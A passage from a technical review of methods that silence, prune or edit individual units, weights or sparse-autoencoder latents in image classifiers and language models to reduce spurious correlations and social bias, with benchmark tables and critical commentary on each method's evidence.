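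But a classifier can also make mistakes on unambiguous images. Suppose a unit responds to webbed feet, and a few landbirds have feet that look slightly webbed. The unit's median might be 0.4 on misclassified landbirds and 0.1 on correctly classified ones, a score of 0.3. For waterbirds, it might be 1.2 on misclassified images and 2.0 on correctly classified ones, a score of −0.8. The method would then zero one of the best units for recognising waterbirds. With two classes this could happen often, because any feature that pushes the classifier towards "waterbird" is likely to be stronger in the landbirds it mistakes for waterbirds.

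The units that Zheng and colleagues visualised show that the score depends on the class. For landbirds, the highest-scoring units respond mainly to water. For waterbirds, the lowest-scoring units, which the method treats as unbiased, respond to parts of birds and to water. Removing units that score as biased for just one class helps here, because the waterbird scores alone would have left the water units in place. But water and webbed feet both make the classifier more likely to predict "waterbird", so the sign of the score may not separate them.

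The damage on Waterbirds seems limited, since NeuronTune's average accuracy there is 94.4%, about the same as DFR's. More classes could make the problem worse, because each one is another chance for a unit to get a positive score and be silenced. If a unit had a 30% chance of a positive score in each class, independently, it would be kept 49% of the time with two classes and 4% of the time with nine. Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronTune on ImageNet-9, which has nine classes, and it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.8% to 93.7%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 37.3%. So the real scores are probably not independent across classes, or the remaining units are enough.

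### Results on four benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Zheng and colleagues also used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never". In CivilComments, it recognises toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group. The text classifier is BERT, an older language model, and the units are the entries of the vector passed to its last layer.

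The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 57.4 (92.6)* | 67.9 (82.4) |
| NeuronTune | None | 92.2 (94.4) | 83.1 (92.0) | 82.4 (89.2) | 72.1 (81.1) |
| NeuronTune, retrained on validation data | None | 92.5 (94.5) | 87.3 (90.3) | 82.7 (89.4) | 72.5 (80.3) |
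| AFR | Tuning | 90.4 (94.2) | 82.0 (91.3) | 68.7 (89.8)* | 73.4 (81.4) |
| DFR, original version | Retraining and tuning | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 70.1 (87.2)* | 74.7 (82.1) |
| DFR, later version | Retraining and tuning | 92.4 (94.9) | 87.0 (92.6) | 81.8 (87.5) | 70.8 (81.7) |

The 25-point gain on CivilComments is misleading because it compares results from two versions of the benchmark. The figures with an asterisk come from a version with a separate group for each identity and label, while Zheng and colleagues list four groups, which merge all the identities into one. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) points out that results on the two versions are not comparable.

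Whether NeuronTune beats DFR depends on which DFR figures one uses. Zheng and colleagues compare it with the later version, by LaBonte and colleagues. In that comparison, NeuronTune retrained on validation data has higher worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. The original version of DFR beats NeuronTune on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Most of these gaps are small. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

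NeuronTune compares more favourably with AFR. AFR's figures in the table depend on group labels for tuning. When Zheng and colleagues selected models by worst-class accuracy instead, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell to 89.0% on Waterbirds and 68.7% on CelebA. NeuronTune, selected in the same way, was 2.8 points higher on Waterbirds and 14.3 points higher on CelebA. This comparison is more relevant when nobody knows the groups in advance.

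### How much the silencing contributes

NeuronTune also balances the classes and retrains the last layer, and these steps improve worst-group accuracy on their own. The next table separates their effects. Its last row comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who retrained the last layer on class-balanced batches from half the validation set without silencing any units.

| Data for finding units | Data for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
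|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No silencing | Training | 82.7 | 53.9 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| Training | Training | 78.0 | 58.5 | 80.0 | 42.0 |
| Validation | Training | 92.2 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 72.1 |
| Half of validation | Other half | 92.5 | 87.3 | 82.7 | 72.5 |
| No silencing | Half of validation | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |

When NeuronTune retrains the last layer on training data, silencing the units it found using validation data adds 9.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, 29.2 on CelebA and 8.7 on MultiNLI. Silencing adds only 0.9 on CivilComments, so nearly all of NeuronTune's performance there comes from its other steps.

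Silencing units identified using training data lowered worst-group accuracy on every dataset except CelebA. On MultiNLI it fell by more than 21 points, although the results varied a lot between runs. A well-trained network makes few mistakes on its training data, and those few may reveal little about how it fails on new examples.

On Waterbirds, held-out data have the further advantage that minority groups make up half of the validation images, compared with 5% of the training images. The dataset's creators gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the validation set, so balancing the classes there also balances the groups. This explains why LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6%, slightly more than NeuronTune, without silencing any units. NeuronTune does not use the group labels, but it also benefits from the validation set's balanced backgrounds.

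CelebA is a better test, because blond men make up about 0.9% of the training and validation images. Retraining on half the validation set without silencing gave 73.7% for LaBonte and colleagues and 73.0% for Zheng and colleagues. With silencing it gave 87.3%. Because the two groups' results without silencing agree closely, this gain of about 14 points is the clearest evidence that silencing itself helps.

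The partial-scaling results on CelebA showed that the gain disappears unless the units are fully silenced. If a mask multiplies the chosen activations by 0.2, the retrained layer can undo the scaling with weights five times as large, but no weight can restore activations multiplied by 0.

A partial mask slows this recovery. In gradient descent with a mask m, the product of the weight and m changes m² times as fast as an unmasked weight would, or 1/25 as fast when m is 0.2. But the retraining ran for 8,000 batches, apparently long enough for the last layer to rely on the biased units again. Average accuracy fits this explanation, since it stayed at 93.8% or 93.9% for every mask from 0.2 to 1 and fell to 90.3% only with full silencing.

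### Later comparisons

More recent papers still tend to use DFR as the benchmark. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with DFR and AFR but not with NeuronTune. The method trains the whole network to depend less on spurious features, then applies DFR to several saved versions of it. With group labels for the validation set, its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer can also even out differences between training methods. In one *ProME* experiment, two ways of training the network gave worst-group accuracies of 78.9% and 69.0% before the last layer was retrained, and 90.3% and 90.6% afterwards.

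Methods that use neither group labels nor retraining gain less. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), an edit made while the model runs raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li et al. (2025) instead learn a transformation that neutralises spurious features, build it into the classifier, and report gains of more than 20 points over ordinary training.

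Differences of one or two percentage points between papers probably mean little. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained last layers on features from four networks, using a deliberately simple training setup. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA ranged from 20% to 84%, and the results for a ResNet-50 were far from published values. According to the paper, its setup and test data differ from those of earlier work.

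Success on these benchmarks may also not carry over to more realistic data. Qiu and colleagues tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from two sources, where the source was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0% with AFR and 59.8% with DFR, but the classifier was still wrong on about two in five images from its worst group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also studied medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that a classifier can still be susceptible to spurious correlations after DFR has improved its worst-group accuracy.

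## Classifiers: pruning units without retraining

NeuronTune retrains the last layer after silencing units, so the remaining weights can adjust. Other methods skip this step. They often work without the original training data, but they don't recover any useful information that the edit removes.

### Pruning units in chest X-ray classifiers

A hospital might obtain a classifier trained elsewhere and find that it misses disease more often in one group of patients than in another. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) introduces a pruning method for this situation. To prune the classifier, the hospital needs some X-rays labelled with the diagnosis and the patient's sex or ethnicity, but the pruned classifier doesn't need the patient's sex or ethnicity as input.

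Their main measure of bias for X-rays is the equal opportunity difference, which is the share of ill patients that the classifier detects in one group minus the share it detects in the other. If it detects 60% in one group and 74% in the other, the difference is −0.14. A yes-or-no prediction has no useful gradient, so for scoring units the researchers replace these shares with the average probability of disease that the classifier gives to ill patients in each group. The method then works greedily:

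1. For each unit, compute the average gradient of this smoothed difference with respect to the unit's value before the activation function.
2. Prune a small fraction of the units, starting with those whose gradients push hardest in the direction of the existing bias.
3. Choose a new decision threshold, then measure the actual difference and the balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on ill and healthy patients) on validation data.
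4. Score the remaining units again and repeat.
5. Keep the version with the smallest difference among those whose balanced accuracy is above a chosen floor.

In convolutional layers, the method prunes single positions within a channel instead of whole channels. It scores each unit by the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the activation. A unit with an activation of 0.01 and a gradient of 1 would therefore rank above one with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.5, although zeroing the first would change the difference by about 0.01 and zeroing the second would change it by about 2.5. Measuring the bias after every step limits the harm from such mistakes, because the final choice doesn't depend on the scores.

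The researchers tested two diagnoses, each with one patient attribute: an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest) with sex, and pneumonia with ethnicity, comparing white patients with Hispanic or Latino patients. The table gives the average equal opportunity difference over 20 splits of the data, with balanced accuracy in brackets. "Fine-tuning" changes all the weights to reduce the same smoothed difference. "Random noise" multiplies the weights by random factors several times and keeps the best result.

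| Attribute | Network | No edit | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | VGG-16 | −0.05 (0.77) | 0.00 (0.76) | −0.01 (0.76) | −0.03 (0.75) |
| Sex | ResNet-18 | −0.05 (0.76) | −0.01 (0.74) | 0.00 (0.76) | 0.00 (0.73) |
| Ethnicity | VGG-16 | −0.14 (0.73) | −0.09 (0.71) | −0.08 (0.71) | −0.11 (0.71) |
| Ethnicity | ResNet-18 | −0.14 (0.73) | −0.11 (0.70) | −0.11 (0.73) | −0.06 (0.65) |

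Pruning nearly closed the small gap between the sexes but left most of the larger gap between ethnic groups. The only method that closed the ethnic gap adjusts each prediction using the patient's recorded ethnicity. Its balanced accuracy was 0.70. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that pruning may have overfitted the validation set, which had only about 1,000 images for pneumonia, or that ethnicity is harder to detect from an X-ray than sex.

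The results don't show much advantage in editing a few units. Fine-tuning all the weights did about as well or slightly better. On ResNet-18, random noise also closed the gap between the sexes, but lowered balanced accuracy by one more point. The noise baseline doesn't show how much the ranking contributes, because it doesn't prune randomly chosen units.

Pruning lowers accuracy more when the bias it removes is larger. Using tables of hospital records, the researchers predicted which patients would die and tried to equalise the share of positive predictions across groups. Closing a gap of 10 percentage points by marital status lowered balanced accuracy by 3 points, and closing a 28-point gap by age lowered it by 7. On census data, pruning cut the gap between the sexes in predictions of high income from 32 points to 4, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50.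 A performance floor can't prevent such a drop if the user sets it too low.

### Changing a single weight

Pruning a unit removes its effect on every class. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, instead change one connection between a unit and a class. To choose it, they add up each unit's activations over the examples of each class, and do the same for the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to each connection. The score of a connection for class c is

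score = (H(G)/H(A)) × G_c × A_c

where A_c and G_c are the totals for class c. H is the entropy of the totals across classes, which is higher when they are spread more evenly. A connection therefore scores highly if its activation and gradient are large for class c, its activations are concentrated in few classes and its gradients are spread over many. The reasoning is that a unit active for only one class says more about the class than a unit active for all of them, while a connection with large gradients for many classes helps to tell more pairs of classes apart.

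A background is not one of the classifier's classes, so Hakemi and colleagues first copy the network and train only the copy's last layer to recognise the background. They score the copy's connections, then edit the corresponding weight in the original. If w is that weight and L is the sum of the squares of all the weights for the class, the new weight is

w′ = −(L − w² + 1)/w

This formula makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. For a class with weights 2, 1 and 1, L is 6, and the first weight changes from 2 to −1.5. The edit therefore makes a unit that counted in favour of the class count against it, rather than silencing it.

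The full change is usually too strong, so the final weight is a mixture, r × w′ + (1 − r) × w. Even a small r can reverse a small weight. If w is 0.1 and the squares of the other weights add up to 1, then w′ is −20, and any r above about 0.5% makes the weight negative. At 13%, apparently the best rate for Waterbirds, the weight would be about −2.5. Several units probably respond to the background, and one large negative weight could offset their combined effect, so the edit may work by cancelling the spurious feature rather than removing it.

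On a ResNet-50, the edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. The original version of DFR scores about the same on Waterbirds and 3.4 points higher on CelebA. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs on unfamiliar backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.1% to 78.3%. The method also worked on a vision transformer, although there was less to correct. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 89.3% to 93.6%, and average accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

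Choosing r requires group labels, although Hakemi and colleagues list their method among those that need none. They increase r until average accuracy drops too far or a different group becomes the worst, and detecting the second change requires knowing each group's accuracy. The copy also needs images labelled by background, and for Waterbirds the researchers trained its last layer on 16,788 of them. The method is therefore closer to DFR than to NeuronTune in the information it uses.

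Shared features limit what editing one weight can achieve. The researchers trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then tried to remove each digit in turn. They succeeded with every digit except 3, probably because 3 shares most of its features with 8.

### Muting sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder might separate features that share a unit, so that an editor can remove one and keep the others. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tried this on image classifiers in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN, April 2026). They train an autoencoder on the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. Using a small set of labelled images, they calculate the correlation between each latent's activation and the presence of the spurious feature. They then set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero. The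 autoencoder turns the remaining latents back into ordinary activations, which the original last layer classifies.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 25 or 200 labelled images per group. ISIC contains photographs of skin tumours. Half of the benign examples show coloured bandages, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do, so the worst group is malignant tumours with bandages.

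| Dataset and network | No edit | Muting, 25 | DFR, 25 | Muting, 200 | DFR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

Muting did best with few labels, probably because it uses them only to rank latents, while DFR has to learn a new last layer from them. Muting even worked on the ResNet-50 when all the labelled images came from one class, which DFR can't use on their own. The advantage mostly disappeared with 200 labels per group, and on AlexNet, an older network, DFR was then better on both datasets. DFR's 83.4% on Waterbirds is about nine points below its published result, so the setups probably differ in other ways.

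The ResNet-50's accuracy on Waterbirds stayed about the same until more than 70% of the latents were muted. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the autoencoder separates spurious and core features well. It could also mean that most latents hardly affect the classification, in which case the result is weak evidence of how precisely the ranking works.

### SHIFT and its automated benchmark

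In SHIFT, a method introduced by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier's output and zeroes those that seem irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of removing latents that detect feminine pronouns from a classifier that guesses whether a text is about a doctor or a nurse. This requires no examples that break the link between gender and profession, but it depends on the person understanding what each latent represents.

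In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automated test of autoencoders. They used short biographies labelled with profession and gender. In one version, they trained a linear classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender instead of profession. They then removed latents and tested the classifier on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses.

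The researchers score each latent by multiplying its direct effect on the classifier's output by the difference between its average activations on the two classes. A language model then reads text that activates the highest-scoring latents and picks out those unrelated to profession. The researchers also tried a version without the language model, in which they rank latents by their effect on a second classifier trained to predict gender. That version is faster but needs gender labels.

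The final score is

S = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on profession, A_abl is its accuracy after the latents are removed, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly to predict profession. If these are 60%, 81% and 95%, S is 21/35 = 0.6, so the edit has achieved 60% of the possible improvement. A negative score means that the edit made the classifier worse. The score covers only this one task, so it wouldn't reveal damage to the model's other abilities.

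Removing latents improved the biased classifiers in both models tested, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and newer types of autoencoder did better than the standard type. The judge made little difference to how the autoencoders compared, as scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81. Its agreement with human ratings on 60 examples was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

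A larger autoencoder isn't necessarily better for editing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included this test, now called spurious correlation removal, in a comparison of more than 200 autoencoders. With a fixed number of latents removed, most types scored worse as they grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, probably because a large autoencoder splits a broad feature such as gender into many narrow ones, so removing twenty latents misses much of it. The exception was the Matryoshka type, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with size.

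### Are latents better than neurons?

In the X-ray experiments, pruning ordinary units without retraining lowered balanced accuracy by between one and three points, though the census result shows that severe damage is possible. NeuronTune also silences ordinary units without severe damage, but it retrains the last layer afterwards. Marks and colleagues describe neurons as too mixed and hard to interpret for many uses. Ahsan and colleagues go further and predict that muting ordinary units would reduce performance "catastrophically", but they did not test this, and the X-ray results suggest it is too strong as a general rule.

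In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise a concept from only a few numbers inside Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers that read the best latents did significantly better than those that read the best residual-stream entries, which scored 0.65. This makes latents look promising for localisation, but it can't settle which kind of unit is better to edit, because the comparison tested detecting features and not removing them. Residual-stream entries are also not the feed-forward units that most neuron edits change, and a latent that detects gender well may not be the only one that carries it. On several of the benchmark's other tasks, simpler methods that don't use autoencoders did better.

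### Units shared by causal and spurious features

If some ordinary units carry both useful and spurious features, an editor could adjust them and zero only the rest. Sun, Tan and colleagues do this for text models in *Unlearning the Spurious Correlations for Improving Generalization of Language Models*. Their method, MacU, starts with lists of words. For sentiment analysis, ChatGPT proposed words that really indicate a positive or negative review, and three students checked them. The spurious words for "positive" are the words that indicate "negative", plus irrelevant words such as "where" and "woman".

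MacU then takes the words that receive the most attention during a prediction and measures how closely they match each list. It uses integrated gradients to measure how strongly each unit affects the two matches. It sets units that matter only for spurious words to zero. For units that matter for both lists, it uses particle swarm optimisation to search for values that give a close match with the causal words and a poor match with the spurious ones. This search tries many combinations of values and gradually moves them towards the best ones found so far.

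Sun and colleagues mapped the units of BERT and found an overlap between causal and spurious units, but they give no percentage. Some of the overlap probably comes from how they define spurious words. "Fail" is a causal word for negative reviews and a spurious word for positive ones, so a unit that directs attention to "fail" can count as both.

They argue that zeroing shared units destroys useful information. On test data similar to the training data, zeroing all the spurious units lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.30% to 89.46% on sentiment and from 84.37% to 83.20% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. MacU raised accuracy slightly, to 90.52% and 84.76%. But spurious features help on data that resemble the training set, so even a perfect edit might lower accuracy there. Comparing the two methods on unfamiliar data would test the argument better.

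MacU improved results on unfamiliar data. Average accuracy over five sentiment datasets, four of them unlike the training data, rose from 81.17% to 84.30%. Over six datasets for the sentence task, it rose from 61.93% to 63.98%. The gains were smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 0.62 and 0.97 percentage points. Avoiding retraining did not always save time. Editing BERT took 1.91 hours on one graphics card, while one competing training method took 1.13 hours.

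The evidence that these units encode spurious features is mixed. Zeroing them made the model attend less to spurious words on both tasks, but amplifying them increased this attention for sentiment and slightly reduced it on SNLI. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reliably show what causes a prediction.

### Learned edits and unbiased subnetworks

*Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) replaces the score with a second network, the agent, which proposes changes to a classifier's weights. The classifier labels comments as toxic or not and has learned to associate words such as "black" with toxicity. The agent's reward is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary comments plus three times its accuracy on a dataset designed to expose this bias. The agent edits the 32 weights of the last layer, either by multiplying each by a number between 0 and 1 or by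 adding a number between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Edit | Accuracy on ordinary comments (%) | Accuracy on the bias test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 54.5 |
| Random multiplication | 79.5 | 54.7 |
| Learned multiplication | 74.7 | 61.7 |
| Random addition | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| Learned addition | 74.9 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased data | 73.7 | 60.6 |

Random changes had almost no effect, so the gain came from choosing the right changes rather than from disturbing the layer. A stronger baseline would try as many random masks as the agent does and keep the one with the highest reward. The learned edits gained about seven points on the bias test but lost about five on ordinary comments, which is about the same trade-off as fine-tuning. As with NeuronTune, retraining the last layer could in principle find the same weights. Malik notes that editing all of a network's layers this way is not yet feasible,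 because the number of possible changes makes the agent's training unstable.

Another approach is to search for a subnetwork that never relied on the spurious feature. In *Out of spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) freeze a trained network and learn a mask that selects which individual weights to keep. They group images by their activations, assuming that images with the same spurious feature lie close together, then train the mask to break up these groups and bring images of the same class together. This needs no group labels. Unlike unit pruning, the method can cut some of a unit's connections and keep others, so a mixed unit could lose its link to the background and still help to recognise the bird. It also requires training to find the mask, although the weights do not change.

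## Language models: silencing units linked to stereotypes

Methods for debiasing language models define bias in different ways, and the definition affects which units the search finds and what an improvement means.

### Bias Neuron Suppression

Liu and colleagues introduced Bias Neuron Suppression in 2024 for BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a hidden word in a sentence. They combined 17 templates, such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___", with 600 flattering or unflattering adjectives. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two groups. They used 19 pairs of groups in nine categories: gender, sexuality, age, socioeconomic status, ethnicity, religion, physical appearance, politics and occupation.

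The method applies integrated gradients to the gap between the two probabilities. Suppose the model gives "female" a probability of 0.30 and "male" 0.10, a gap of 0.20. If a unit's activation is 2 and the average gradient of the gap is 0.04, the unit's score is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. Zeroing that unit alone would reduce the gap to about 0.12.

Scoring the gap rather than each probability matters a great deal. A unit that adds 0.05 to both "female" and "male" doesn't affect the gap, but it would score highly if each word were scored separately. Liu and colleagues tried separate scoring and zeroed the units that mattered for either group ("separate scores" in the table below), which badly damaged the models. DPCE and AutoDebias are earlier methods that fine-tune the model.

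| Model | Edit | SS | LMS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.93 | 87.29 | 75.19 |
| BERT | Bias Neuron Suppression | 52.78 | 86.64 | 81.82 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.46 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| RoBERTa | DPCE | 64.09 | 92.95 | 66.67 |
| RoBERTa | AutoDebias | 59.63 | 68.52 | 55.38 |
| RoBERTa | Separate scores | 53.82 | 30.61 | 28.27 |
| RoBERTa | Bias Neuron Suppression | 57.43 | 91.39 | 77.81 |
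| FairBERTa | None | 58.62 | 91.90 | 76.06 |
| FairBERTa | Bias Neuron Suppression | 53.44 | 91.05 | 84.79 |

The best ICAT score, 84.79, came from zeroing units in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that its developers had already trained on text altered to counter stereotypes. Because of that training, FairBERTa scored 76.06 before any units were zeroed. Zeroing units in ordinary RoBERTa gave 77.81, so by this measure it worked slightly better than the retraining alone.

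The edits were small. In BERT, the method found an average of 14.57 units per search for ethnicity, 1.09 for gender and fewer than four for each of the other categories. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units barely changed the gap. For ethnicity, an average of 10.97 units stayed the same when only the template changed, but just 0.34 did when the pair of groups or the type of adjective changed, so an edit aimed at one stereotype may leave most others in place.

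The search covered nine categories, but the tests of the edit covered fewer. StereoSet includes gender, profession, race and religion, but Liu and colleagues report only overall scores. They also measured the probability gap for gender, appearance and two ethnic pairs. These tests don't show whether zeroing units reduced bias about sexuality, age, socioeconomic status or politics.

Liu and colleagues also compared where the bias units were in RoBERTa and FairBERTa. Retraining hardly changed their number, which averaged 10.35 before and 10.06 after. But the share in the last of the twelve layers fell from 36.4% to 26.4%, and the share in the first two rose from 2.9% to 26.0%. Liu and colleagues speculate that retraining works by moving these units away from the output, where they have more influence. However, the nearly constant number is weak evidence that the bias remained. The cutoff for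 counting as a bias unit is a fifth of the highest score, so halving every unit's score would select the same units.

### Newer models and more languages

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) applies the same kind of score to three models trained to follow instructions. It uses pairs of sentences such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. The model fills in the missing group, and the score measures how much each unit raises the probability of the stereotyped answer relative to the other. Unlike Liu and colleagues' absolute gap, this score shows which of the two answers a unit favors.

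Gamboa and colleagues compared this with a score based only on activations. This score selects units that are often active on sentences with one kind of bias and rarely active on other text, including Wikipedia articles. The table shows BBQ bias scores for ambiguous questions, where 0 is ideal, and accuracy on general knowledge questions.

| Model | Bias, no edit | Bias, activation score | Bias, gradient score | Accuracy, no edit (%) | Accuracy, gradient score (%) |
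|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0 | 39.5 |

The units selected by the gradient score had a larger effect on bias in all three models, but the model with the largest improvement also lost the most general ability. If guessing gives 25% accuracy, Llama lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Some of the improvement may come from this damage, because a model that chooses between the two people at random has a bias score near zero.

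These tests covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The Filipino data used to find the units covered only gender and sexual orientation. The study had no separate category for race or appearance. The table gives one bias score per model, which could hide a category that got worse.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gamboa and colleagues found many shared units. Their lists of the top 500 units for each category overlapped by 11.4% to 80.8% between two categories, and lists for two languages overlapped by 6.6% to 30.6%. A list of 500 probably includes some units that affect many kinds of answer, which would also help explain the loss of accuracy. Other recent work changes how researchers choose the prompts. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, for example, first searches for adjectives and nouns that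 trigger stereotypes, then uses integrated gradients to find the units responsible.

### Bias-neuron elimination

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, define bias as whatever pulls a model towards a wrong answer. For a multiple-choice question, they take the incorrect option that the model considers most likely. With a as a unit's activation and P as the probability of an answer, the score is

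score = a × ∂P(wrong)/∂a − max(a × ∂P(right)/∂a, 0)

The subtraction protects units that the model needs to give any answer. If a unit contributes 0.06 to the wrong answer and 0.05 to the right one, its score is only 0.01. The method takes each unit's highest score over the tokens of a question and adds up these scores for twenty questions, giving more weight to questions where the wrong answer is more likely. It then averages over ten phrasings of the instruction.

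Yang and colleagues removed the top-scoring units, including some in attention blocks, and chose how many to remove based on accuracy on a development set. The next table gives accuracy on three BBQ categories for three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-following model from Google, with the number of removed units in brackets.

| Category | 250 million parameters | 780 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
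| Socioeconomic status | 65.6 → 71.7 (11) | 66.7 → 85.1 (30) | 82.9 → 93.1 (59) |
| Age | 43.6 → 60.3 (170) | 53.6 → 73.6 (92) | 77.0 → 88.5 (59) |
| Disability | 43.4 → 62.9 (68) | 53.3 → 76.1 (143) | 67.5 → 87.9 (59) |

On the smallest model, removing random units left accuracy on socioeconomic status at 65.6%, so the choice of units mattered. Removing the units found for socioeconomic status also raised accuracy on age and disability, and the model kept its ability on ordinary language tasks.

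The smallest edit for a social bias removed 11 units. The claim in the paper's abstract that as few as three units can be enough comes from an edit for QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and that edit lowered accuracy slightly, from 91.12% to 90.99%. Removing four units from the smallest model did improve a different language task, also unrelated to stereotypes, raising its accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 61.0% to 73.3%.

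Higher accuracy on BBQ doesn't necessarily mean less stereotyping. Suppose a model is asked 100 ambiguous questions and answers "unknown" to 50, gives the stereotyped answer to 30 and the opposite one to 20. Its bias score is 0.5 × (2 × 30/50 − 1) = 0.10. After an edit, it might answer "unknown" to 70, give the stereotyped answer to 27 and the opposite one to 3. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, but the bias score has also risen, to 0.3 × (2 × 27/30 − 1) = 0.24. Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not the bias score, and their method counts any likely wrong answer as biased, whichever group it names. They also did not test the BBQ categories for gender, race, religion, nationality, sexual orientation or appearance.

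### Interpretable neuron editing

A search for gender bias can also pick out units that a model needs for almost everything. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, found two such units in an early layer of Llama-7B. Both ranked among the ten most important units for gender across 1,000 sentences. Zeroing these two lowered accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The two units respond to the marker that opens every text, so they are active whatever the text is about.

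Other units did encode gender. One in an attention block had a value of 0.38 for "The guard is a" and −0.41 for "The nurse is a". Positive values make words such as "himself" and "gentleman" more likely, and negative values do the same for words such as "herself" and "actress". Setting the unit to zero therefore removes both effects.

Yu and Ananiadou's method, interpretable neuron editing, tries to keep the gender units and filter out the general ones:

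1. Collect 150 candidates. These are the 50 feed-forward units and 50 attention units that most raise the log-probability of the predicted word, plus 50 earlier feed-forward units that most strongly affect those attention units.
2. Discard candidates that act mainly at the opening marker.
3. Zero each remaining candidate separately, measure the effect on both gender bias and arithmetic, and choose 50 to edit.

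The early steps make the last one computationally practical, since Llama-7B has 483,328 units by the paper's count. The table compares the full method with editing the top 50 units from a similar ranking without the filters, and with fine-tuning on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. The gender gap is the difference in how well the model predicts paired sentences about men and women.

| Llama-7B | ICAT | Gender gap | Science (%) | Reading (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
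|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.5 | 0.95 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Interpretable neuron editing | 61.6 | 0.81 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| Ranking without filters | 70.4 | 0.73 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

The filters kept the model's abilities intact but reduced bias only modestly. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, ICAT rose only from 60.1 to 61.0. Fine-tuning reduced bias more on both models but did more damage to their performance in science and reading.

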